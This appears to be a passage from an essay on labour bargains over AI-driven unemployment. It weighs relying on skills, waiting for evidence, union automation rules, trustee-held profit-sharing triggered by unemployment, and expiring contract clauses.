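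Some abilities are good to have whether or not anybody pays for them. A retired engineer who takes up the cello at 70 isn't wasting her time, even if software can play better. People who can argue well and read a budget also make better citizens, and it would be strange for a school to stop teaching these skills just because employers no longer wanted them.

Relying on abilities permanently is riskier. A profession that thinks it is irreplaceable sees no need to bargain early, and if its leverage halves every two years, waiting six years leaves it with an eighth of what it had. Training can also go to waste. If a government spends $40,000 per student on a four-year course and machines learn the skill in the third year, the students would have been better off with $40,000 in shares. And if only a few gifted people have the last skills that machines lack, relying on abilities protects only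 those people.

### The case for waiting

Some people think it is too early to make these deals. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that a social contract written now would lack credibility and a coalition to enforce it, so AI companies should first help society measure what is happening to jobs. The people affected should help negotiate the eventual bargain, and nobody yet knows who most of them are. The essay guesses that a real backlash will come if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI.

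Early rules can also protect the wrong people. Under the dockworkers' contract, clerks must visually confirm every container movement through the gate in real time, and a recording doesn't count. If software can do this as well, shippers and their customers are paying for unnecessary work, while a copywriter who lost her job to a chatbot gets nothing.

Rules may also slow useful technology. According to USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), most eastern ports have no new land and can grow only by packing more containers into the same space. It cites a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes. The employers published this during a labour dispute, but the trade-off is real. If radiologists everywhere had won a ban on image-reading software in 2016, the successful Swedish breast-screening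 trial could not have taken place.

If people wait for evidence of mass unemployment, many will have lost the power to strike by the time it arrives. They would still have their votes, but Trammell and Ho warn that the number of politically feasible options may begin to fall even as technology offers more ways to share control of machines.

A deal that takes effect only if it is needed would avoid some of these problems. An AI company could promise to share its profits if unemployment passed 8 percent, but by then it might have little reason to keep its word. Placing shares with an independent trustee now would be safer. The trustee would distribute them if unemployment passed 8 percent, or return them after 20 years if it never did. Workers and companies would still argue about how to measure unemployment, and a government would have to protect the trustee.

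Another compromise is to make rules that expire. The writers' agreement ends in May 2030 and the dockworkers' contract that September, so a clause that turns out to be foolish need not last long. But the good clauses will expire too, and both unions will then have to bargain for them again with whatever leverage they still have.
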